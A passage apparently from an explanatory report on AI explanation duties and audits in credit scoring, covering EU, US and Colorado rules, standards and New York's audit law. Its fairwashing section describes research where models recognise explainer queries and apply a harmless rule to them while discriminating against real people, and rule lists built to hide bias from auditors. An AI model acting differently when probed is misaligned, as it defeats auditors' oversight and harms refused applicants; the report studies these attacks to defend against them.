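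Adding a loan officer would therefore not free the bank from this duty. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it mostly fills the gap that Article 22 leaves for decisions people make with AI advice. It may give the applicant less detail about the model than the GDPR does. "The main elements of the decision" could mean the officer's reasons for refusing her, with the score as one of them, while the CJEU reads the GDPR as requiring an account of how the system used her data.

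Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU governments gave final approval to changes to the AI Act in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The postponed deadlines have been in force since July, according to a German report (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The main duties for credit scoring now start in December 2027.

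Whether the delay also covers Article 86 is less certain. The article is among the Act's provisions on remedies, outside the chapter with the main high-risk duties, which suggests it kept its original date. But the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that it cannot take effect before the other rules for those systems. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a refused applicant is safer relying on the GDPR where it applies.

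In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a first compromise draft among EU governments appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

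The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but mentions no change to Article 22, so the governments probably left the article unchanged. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The institutions will then negotiate, and could still revive the change to Article 22. For now, the existing article and the CJEU's interpretation of it remain in force.

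### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot tell her only that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a copy and dispute errors. Lawyers call these messages adverse-action notices.

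CK had to fight for years to learn anything useful, while an American applicant normally gets reasons within weeks. But those reasons can lack detail, because under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice could therefore list "number of accounts" without indicating whether she had too many or too few.

The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, much as a SHAP attribution depends on the reference customer. Both assume that each factor has a score of its own, as on a traditional points-based scorecard. In the example bank's model, holding many accounts has no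 single score, because its effect depends on whether the customer has missed a payment.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The first law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, starting on 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

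In *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that Colorado's new AI law drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to inform people and keep records. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and insurance. A tool can be covered even if a person makes the final decision.

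A company that refuses someone must, within 30 days, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must consider the underlying evidence rather than default to the tool's output. These requirements address several of the weaknesses in human oversight described earlier, although the "commercially reasonable" qualification could let a company refuse a costly review.

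The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The law does not expressly give the refused person the same information. For loans, the federal notice supplies it. A lender can use one notice for both laws if it meets the requirements of each. A rejected job applicant generally has no equivalent federal right to reasons. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on these notices and reviews by 1 January 2027, and those rules could require more detail.

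Colorado's notice rules, unlike the CJEU's ruling, let a company withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a court or regulator, as long as it tells the person that it is withholding something. Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A refused applicant who suspects a claim of secrecy is false can complain to the attorney general, but cannot sue under that law as CK did under the GDPR.

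### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

A company that owes an explanation has to choose how to produce it. To help with that choice, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against the AI Act's requirements. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the methods that at least ten surveys cited. They then rated each one from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including stability and brevity.

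A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, an explanation must include the features that influenced the output and no others, give similar results for similar cases, and be brief. Resistance to manipulation is a partial requirement. The method must also be able to explain an individual decision after the fact. The score of method $a$ for legal duty $r$ is

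$$S(a,r) = \frac{1}{|R_r|} \sum_{p \in R_r} \frac{\sum_{s \in p} \lambda_s \, q(a,s)}{\sum_{s \in p} \lambda_s}$$

Here $R_r$ is the set of required property groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), $s$ is a property in group $p$, and $q$ is the method's rating divided by 5. The weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one.

Applying this formula to the published ratings gives the following scores for Article 86. The tenth method, partial dependence plots, is ineligible because it describes a model's average behaviour and cannot explain one person's result.

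| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (contrasts with other outcomes) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE (curves for one person) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
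| RuleFit (rules and linear terms) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Surrogate decision trees | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for the Act's other two sets of explanation duties, with 0.84 for the set covering human oversight and the information providers must give deployers, and 0.76 for technical documentation.

The ratings are the weak point. ChatGPT-4o drafted them, and the researchers then reviewed them against the literature and changed every score. That suggests the draft was a poor guide, though it may still have influenced their judgement. They settled disagreements by discussion and do not report how often they disagreed. The ratings are also relative, so a 5 means a method did well compared with the other nine.

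Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking did not change. They did not test the ratings in the same way. SHAP's top faithfulness rating holds only for exact Shapley values. If an approximation lost one point on each of the two faithfulness ratings and two points on stability, its score would fall to 0.64, and it would drop from first place to fifth, behind CEM and DiCE.

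None of the seven properties measures whether the explanation helps a person contest a decision. The counterfactual method DiCE loses most of its points for stability, because it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs. But two counterfactuals can both be true, and an applicant may benefit from seeing both. ICE, which shows how one person's result changes as a single feature varies, closely matches the CJEU's suggestion, yet it comes sixth, partly because it needs a separate curve for each feature. Sovrano and colleagues propose that legal and technical experts test the scoring in real deployments, and they do not present the scores as proof of compliance. Tests with people who have to contest decisions would be at least as useful.

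### A true explanation can hide the mistake

The example bank's model shows how a faithful attribution can fail. Suppose the refused applicant did miss a payment, but the bank's records still include several accounts she has closed. Her true number of accounts is typical. The model scored her at 30, but with the correct data she would have scored 40 and received the loan. The bank could truthfully tell her any of the following.

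| What the bank tells her | Would it lead her to the mistake? |
|---|---|
| Her score was 30 and the threshold is 40 | No |
| The missed payment lowered her score most | No, because she did miss a payment |
| The missed payment counted for −20 points and the accounts for 0 | No, because the accounts seem irrelevant |
| The data the bank used, with the values it recorded for her | Yes, if she checks every entry |
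| With a typical number of accounts, she would have scored 40 | Yes |

The attributions of −20 and 0 are exact Shapley values, so they contain no calculation error. Yet they draw her attention away from the one fact she could successfully dispute. A faithful attribution can therefore fail to serve the purpose the CJEU gave to the right to an explanation.

Comparing her with a customer who had also missed a payment would draw her attention to the accounts. But the bank would need to know where the mistake was before it could choose the most useful comparison.

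A single counterfactual can fail in the same way. Suppose instead that her accounts are recorded correctly and the missed payment is the mistake. The counterfactual could still point to the accounts, and she might close some and reapply without learning that correcting the missed payment would have raised her score to 60. The bank would serve her better by telling her how changing each item in her record would affect her score. That fits the Court's suggestion, which refers to variations in the data and not just to the smallest change that reverses the decision. With more features, the bank would also have to cover some combinations of changes, since two small mistakes could matter together.

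A person can object to the use of accurate data. The Vienna expert's list gave CK's sex as an example of the data the agency had processed. If she thought using it was unlawful, she could object even if changing it would not have altered the result. An explanation that lists only the most influential features might not tell her that the agency had used it, so she would need the full list of data as well as an account of what mattered most.

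The most useful explanation for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal would list the values the bank recorded for her and show how changing them would affect the decision. This would be short enough to read if the model used a handful of features, but a bank whose model used more than a hundred would have to group or select them, and could leave out the one that was wrong. She would also have to trust the bank's statement about the effects, because she cannot run the model herself. A data protection authority or court could test that statement if the bank had kept the version of the model it used to refuse her.

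## How laws and technical standards make transparency checkable

An authority that examines the bank's explanations needs something to compare them with. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent", but two competent assessors could disagree about whether the bank's scoring model is. Lawmakers chose a broad phrase because the same law covers credit scoring, medical devices and border control. More detailed documents have to turn the phrase into questions with definite answers.

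### From a legal phrase to a test result

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A technical standard could make this more precise, for example by requiring a bank's refusal letter to name every factor that would have reversed the decision on its own. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so a bank can ignore a "should" and still comply.

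An assessment procedure would then describe the test. An assessor might take 1,000 refused applications, change one factor at a time to its reference value, rerun the model and note which changes reverse the refusal. The metric would be the share of letters that name every factor whose change reversed the refusal. The provider or an outside certifier would compare the result with a threshold and sign a declaration or certificate.

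The metric determines whether this test would find the fault in the bank's letters. Changing either the missed payment or the number of accounts would have reversed the bank's decision to refuse the applicant, but her letter names only the missed payment. The letter fails a test that requires it to name every such factor, but passes one that requires only a reason that could have reversed the decision. Both tests are reasonable readings of Article 13(1). If 900 of the 1,000 letters pass the stricter test, someone still has to decide whether 90% is good enough.

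India has taken this approach further for fairness. Agarwal and Nene describe a standard from the country's Telecommunication Engineering Centre that starts with a questionnaire about the risk of bias, then sets thresholds for unfair bias, then tests the system through process reviews, metrics and scenarios. It is limited to tabular data and supervised learning, which would include most credit models. The government is funding a tool that will run the tests and combine several fairness metrics into one score. A combined score is convenient, but a good result on one metric could offset a bad result on another. The last step, certification, was still under discussion when Agarwal and Nene wrote.

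### One credit model under the AI Act

The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. If the bank builds its own model and uses it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. The table lists the bank's main duties and who would normally see the results.

| Duty | What the bank must do | Who normally sees the result |
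|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Supervisor, on request |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; examine them for bias | Supervisor, on request |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Describe the design, data, tests and oversight measures | Supervisor, on request |
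| Logging (Article 12) | Make the system record events automatically | The bank's own staff; supervisor, on request |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | State the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks | Deployer; the public, through an EU database |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check compliance and sign a declaration | Supervisor; the public, through the database |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enter the system in the EU database | The public |
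| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Collect data on performance in use | Supervisor, on request |

Article 9 requires the bank, as the provider, to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not set an acceptable level, so the bank chooses the thresholds for its own tests. A supervisor can disagree, but usually only after the model is in use.

The technical documentation gives a supervisor the most material to check. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* text, it must cover what the system is designed to optimise for, the reasons for the main design choices, and the assumptions about the people the system is meant to be used on. It must include datasheets on where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics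 are appropriate, which makes it harder to report only the most favourable ones.

Annex IV has weaker requirements for explanations. The provider must assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the system's output, but Annex IV does not require evidence that explanations are faithful or stable. The bank could document that it uses SHAP, describe the settings correctly, and never mention that its letters leave out the accounts.

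The instructions for use have a similar weakness. They must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a direct way to meet this requirement, but Article 13 does not name a technique or set a minimum quality.

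Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. It does not expressly require the bank to record an explanation with each score. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but banks must keep theirs under financial-services rules, which may require longer. CK's dispute lasted years, so a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could be unable to reconstruct a contested decision.

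A credit model's entry in the registration database must include the instructions for use, so the refused applicant could look up the model's stated accuracy and known limitations. She would not find the technical documentation or anything about her own case.

After release, the bank must collect and analyse data on how its credit model performs, and report serious incidents to its supervisor, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the model would count. The supervisor, normally the national financial regulator, can demand the documentation and fine the bank up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

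### Who checks the system

The provider of a credit model checks it before release. The European Commission's *Article 43* text assigns credit scoring, recruitment and most other stand-alone high-risk uses to "internal control". Under this procedure, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that it developed the model as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the label showing that a maker declares its product meets EU rules. The marking therefore records the provider's own conclusion, and the model can be used to refuse people credit before any outsider has read the documentation.

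Some AI systems must be checked by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. For AI in products such as medical devices, the laws on those products determine whether this is required. A provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. It must use a notified body if it has not, or if no harmonised standards or substitute specifications exist. Publishing standards will therefore reduce the number of biometric systems that an outsider has to check. This is defensible if the standards are detailed enough to leave little to judgement, but standards that mostly describe procedures would make it risky.

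A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Systems that keep learning in use are partly exempt, because changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A bank whose model updates itself within documented limits might never have to reassess it, even though each update could change the reasons the bank gives in its letters.

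The Commission can require notified bodies to assess credit scoring and other uses that are now self-assessed, without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

Self-assessment is easier when a harmonised standard exists, because following one creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the provider is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks the recognised European standards organisations to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. The presumption then applies. A supervisor who thought the bank's model was too opaque would have to show that the model broke the law even though the bank had followed the standard.

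Providers do not have to use these standards. A provider that doesn't use them has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation and defend them without the presumption of conformity.

### The European standards in late 2026

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the EU shows that a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were then due to start.

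In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten their procedure to save time. A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the vote, and that comments from the enquiry would go into the next version. The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary.

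The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC announced it in July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. It appears to have been the only AI Act standard cited by then.

A separate draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Without a citation, it gives providers no presumption of conformity. The draft on risk management was also at an early stage in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that it went out for enquiry only in May.

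EN 18286 applies to all sectors and sets requirements for how a provider organises its work. As with ISO/IEC 42001, compliance is evidence that the provider has a working process, but it does not show that refusal letters are correct. The standard is less useful to banks than to other providers, such as companies that sell them scoring software, because the Act lets banks meet most of its quality management duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

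Agarwal and Nene mention a more specific standard, IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association that sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. At a higher level, the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at the next, what it would do in a different situation, which is what the refused applicant needs to know. An assessor can easily check whether a system has this function, but a system can have it and still give answers that aren't faithful. Meeting the standard also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

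Until the Commission cites a standard on transparency, each provider has to design its own test of whether its system is transparent enough. Two banks could therefore pass different tests and give applicants explanations of very different quality.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Late standards were one of the main reasons for amending the Act. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that they and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance harder than expected. It set the following timetable.

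| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties start for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties start for AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

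The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the governments insisted on fixed dates. Companies can now plan with more certainty, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if the transparency standard is still missing.

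Older systems get a large exemption. If a system was already in use before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank puts its model into service in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it could still be refusing people in 2030 without the documentation, logs or instructions that a newer model would need. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for complying. The law firm Cooley notes that the exemption covers a type of system, so once a supplier has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling more.

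The changes to documentation mostly help smaller companies. The Commission will produce a simplified technical documentation form, which notified bodies must accept. Small and medium-sized firms may use it, as may somewhat larger firms called "small mid-caps". The form must still cover the elements in Annex IV. The Commission also lost its power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans and will publish a voluntary one instead. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, points out that the underlying duties on risk management, documentation and conformity assessment have not changed.

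Public bodies that enforce equality law can now obtain the documentation through the supervisor, which must ask the provider for it where necessary. This could help an equality body that receives several complaints about the same lender, if the supervisor responds quickly.

To find out whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. It applies now, so the bank can test its model before the main duties start.

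The bank may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but Parliament and the governments rejected it. The bank must also restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

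These safeguards protect applicants' privacy but make the results harder to check. The bank may not send the data to other parties or give them access to it, so an outside auditor might be unable to repeat the test. Once the data is deleted, even a court might have only the bank's report to rely on. Article 4a also does not require the deployers and other providers it newly covers to test for bias.

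### The voluntary route in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these duties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides managing AI risk into four functions. An organisation sets up responsibilities and policies ("govern"), works out the system's context and risks ("map"), tests and tracks those risks ("measure"), and decides what to do about them ("manage").

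NIST's framework treats transparency and explainability as separate qualities of a trustworthy system, and its "measure" function includes explaining and documenting the model. But it sets no required level for either and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST does not certify anyone. A lender could follow the framework carefully, discover the fault in its letters, decide that the risk was tolerable and send them anyway. The lender's legal exposure would come from other rules, such as those on adverse-action notices.

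A voluntary framework can gain legal force when a law refers to it. Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the state has since replaced, would have given companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise followed the NIST framework or a comparable one. This resembles the European presumption of conformity, except that the company would have had to prove its defence.

The American approach lets a lender adopt a useful test without waiting for a committee to write a standard or for the standard to be officially cited. But the lender doesn't have to show the results to anyone outside. Agarwal and Nene criticise both the AI Act and the NIST framework for lacking the detailed procedures that would make assessments consistent.

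### Who decides how much bias is acceptable

Article 10 requires the bank to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it sets no numerical limit. In the earlier example, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of one group and 50% of another. A standard that limited the gap in approval rates to ten percentage points would forbid this, while one that required equal treatment of creditworthy applicants would allow it.

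Critics object that private organisations will end up making this choice. Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the draft Act would happen in standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights. Large companies can pay experts to attend years of committee meetings, which people affected by the standards, such as refused loan applicants, cannot afford to do. The presumption of conformity gives the committee's choices much of the force of law.

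The shortened procedure strengthens this objection, because a criticism raised during the enquiry may affect only the next version of a standard. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the work easier to follow. Readers usually have to buy the finished standards, although the CJEU ruled in a 2024 case about toy safety that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required access to them.

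Defenders reply that lawmakers divided the work this way on purpose. Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission also has the final say over which standards count, and according to its *General FAQ*, it reviews each one against the Act before citing it. If the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own specifications. A bank that follows every standard can still lose a discrimination case, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act.

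The standards organisations have also tried to involve more people. The enquiry stage is open to stakeholders, and the committee has set up a special group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

These replies answer the charge that nobody supervises the standards bodies, but they do not settle how much bias is acceptable. The Commission checks whether a standard matches the Act, but the Act sets no limit on bias. Consumer groups such as ANEC can take part in standard-setting, but their participation alone does not show how often they change the outcome.

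A standards committee can avoid choosing a fairness measure by requiring each provider to choose one and justify it, much as Annex IV already does for performance metrics. The bank then makes the choice, and it has a financial interest in which measure is used. EN 18286 suggests that this is at least as likely as a committee imposing its own values, because a standard about procedures can let the provider set the difficult numbers.

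It would be better if lawmakers or financial supervisors chose the fairness measure for lending and its limit, and standards bodies specified how to test it. For explanations, lawmakers could likewise decide whether a refusal letter must name every factor that could have reversed the decision on its own, and standards bodies could define the sample, reference values and calculation for checking this.

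## Independent audits and what they have found

Under the AI Act, a bank usually tests its own credit model. An independent auditor is an outsider who examines a system and reports on it to others. The auditor needs a criterion, such as a rule that a credit refusal letter must name every factor that would have reversed the refusal on its own, because without one the report is only an opinion. The auditor also needs evidence of how the system behaves, enough access to choose that evidence without the bank's help, and enough independence to report a result the bank dislikes. New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since 2023, but its law has turned out to be weak on all four points.

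### What an auditor can learn from different kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access, the most limited kind, can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. This is enough to find the fault in the bank's letters, because the auditor can change the number of accounts in the refused applicant's input and compare the result with the reason in her letter.

An auditor can also use queries to find out whether a model uses a protected characteristic directly, by changing an applicant's recorded sex and leaving everything else the same. But a model that never receives anyone's sex can still put women at a disadvantage through other features, such as gaps in employment, and this test would miss it. The auditor also cannot try every input. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions has more than a trillion possible combinations of answers, so a rare failure may never come up.

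An auditor who can see inside the model (white-box access) can look for failures more directly. The auditor can read every term of an EBM, or trace a neural network's internal calculations and use them to search for inputs that cause failures. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, but companies worry that outsiders will copy their models. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point to a compromise from Casper's work, in which auditors run whatever tests they like through an interface without seeing the model's parameters.

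Company records and staff can show what the model alone can't, such as whom the bank refused, how often loan officers overrode the score, and whether a validator had already objected to the letters.

| Access | What the auditor could learn about the bank | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether changing one input reverses a refusal, and whether the letter names it | Rare failures; whether the bank uses this same model on real applicants |
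| Model internals | The terms of a simple model; code that treats test inputs differently | Whom the bank refused; how loan officers used the score |
| Records and staff | Real approval rates by group; thresholds; earlier objections | Anything the bank did not record or does not hand over |

More access helps an auditor less if the company selects the evidence. Fukuchi and colleagues demonstrated that a company can pick a sample of its data that looks fair and is hard to recognise as biased. An auditor can avoid this by drawing the sample from the complete decision log, but only if the company has to provide the log. New York's law does not require companies to give auditors access. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors working under the law described serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed.

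### How a misleading explanation can pass an audit

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values when it may not. A company can do this by giving an auditor an explanation that imitates the model well but looks fairer than the model is.

Suppose a lender's hidden model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. The lender gives the auditor a short list of rules that supposedly describes the model. The rules match the model's decisions except that they approve 50 women whom the model refused. The share of matching decisions, which researchers call the explanation's fidelity, is 95%. Yet an auditor who relied on the rules would find a gap of 10 percentage points between the approval rates of men and women, half the model's actual gap of 20.

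Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search for such rules in 2019. Their program, LaundryML, first records the hidden model's decisions for a group of people. It then looks for rule lists $c$ that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{error}(c) + \beta\,\mathrm{unfairness}(c) + \lambda K$$

where the error is the share of decisions the rules get wrong compared with the hidden model, the unfairness is the gap in favourable decisions between two groups, and $K$ is the number of rules. Raising $\beta$ produces explanations that look fairer but match the model less well. The researchers generated 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings, kept those that showed less than half of the model's real gap, and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

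On US census data, the hidden model predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 13 percentage points. The chosen rules showed a gap of 5.8 points and matched the model's predictions 90.8% of the time. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second in the hidden model and last in the rules. The attack worked less well on ProPublica's data about reoffending, where the rules cut the racial gap from 17 points to 8 but disagreed with the model on a quarter of cases. An auditor who checked how often the rules matched the model would probably have rejected that explanation.

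Individuals were easier to mislead. The researchers treated a prediction of low income as a rejection and examined 2,634 rejected women for whom the model was noticeably unfair among people with similar records. At the highest setting of $\beta$, they found an explanation for each woman that agreed with her rejection and showed no gap between men and women like her. A woman who received such an explanation could not have discovered the unfairness from it.

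Testing an explanation on people the company did not know about mostly fails to reveal that it is misleading, according to *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021). The study used four datasets, four kinds of hidden model and four measures of fairness. Simple explanations that showed less than half of the real unfairness still matched the hidden model's decisions more than 92% of the time on the census data, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on the COMPAS data and 90% on credit-card defaults. They performed about as well on people outside the group they were designed for. They also worked for other models. In one test, an explanation that matched a neural network 95% of the time matched three other models 93% to 95% of the time, so a company could keep using it after updating its model.

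The credit-card figure is less worrying than it sounds, because the hidden models' gap in favourable predictions was only two or three points. The gaps on the COMPAS data were large, at 24 to 28 points, but explanations that hid half of the gap could disagree with the model on nearly one case in five. The census data are the most worrying case, because explanations could make a gap of 16 or 17 points look half as large with little loss of fidelity.

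A company can manipulate attributions as well. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP query the model with altered records, many of them unrealistic. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can learn to recognise these records and apply a harmless rule to them while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests.

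These experiments show that fairwashing is possible, but they do not document any company doing it. They also assume that the auditor judges fairness from the explanation. An auditor with the lender's full decision log and applicants' sex could count the 300 men and 200 women the lender approved, without relying on the rule list. Measuring outcomes directly is therefore the best defence where the auditor can get the data.

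An auditor who has to use an explanation can benefit from calculating its fidelity separately for each group. In the lending example, fidelity is 95% overall, but 100% for men and 90% for women. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that such patterns might be used to train software to detect fairwashing, though they did not build it. They did test a way to measure how much room a company has to cheat. The auditor sets a minimum fidelity and searches for the fairest-looking explanation that meets it. If that explanation looks far fairer than the model, the company's own explanation is weak evidence of fairness, though this does not prove that the company cheated. The room to cheat was greater on the census data than on the COMPAS data, which fits the results of the attacks.

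If a model can recognise test records, an auditor can test it with real applications or inspect the code. Rudin recommends interpretable models, which need no separate explanation, but the auditor must still confirm that the company uses the model it showed them.

### How New York City measures bias

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's judgement.

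The employer decides whether its tool meets this definition. An employer whose recruiters give the score and an interview equal weight could conclude that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues searched for the audits in an earlier study and called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

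US agencies generally follow the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool does not violate the rule. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission describes the rule as "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other threshold. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it might violate discrimination law.

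The ratio also depends on which applicants the auditor counts. Suppose the tool rejected another 20 applicants whose sex the employer never recorded. The auditor leaves them out and reports 0.8, but the true ratio depends on how many of them were women and how many were men.

| The 20 uncounted applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
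| All women | 50 of 100 | 40 of 120 | 0.67 |
| Ten men and ten women | 50 of 110 | 40 of 110 | 0.80 |
| All men | 50 of 120 | 40 of 100 | 0.96 |

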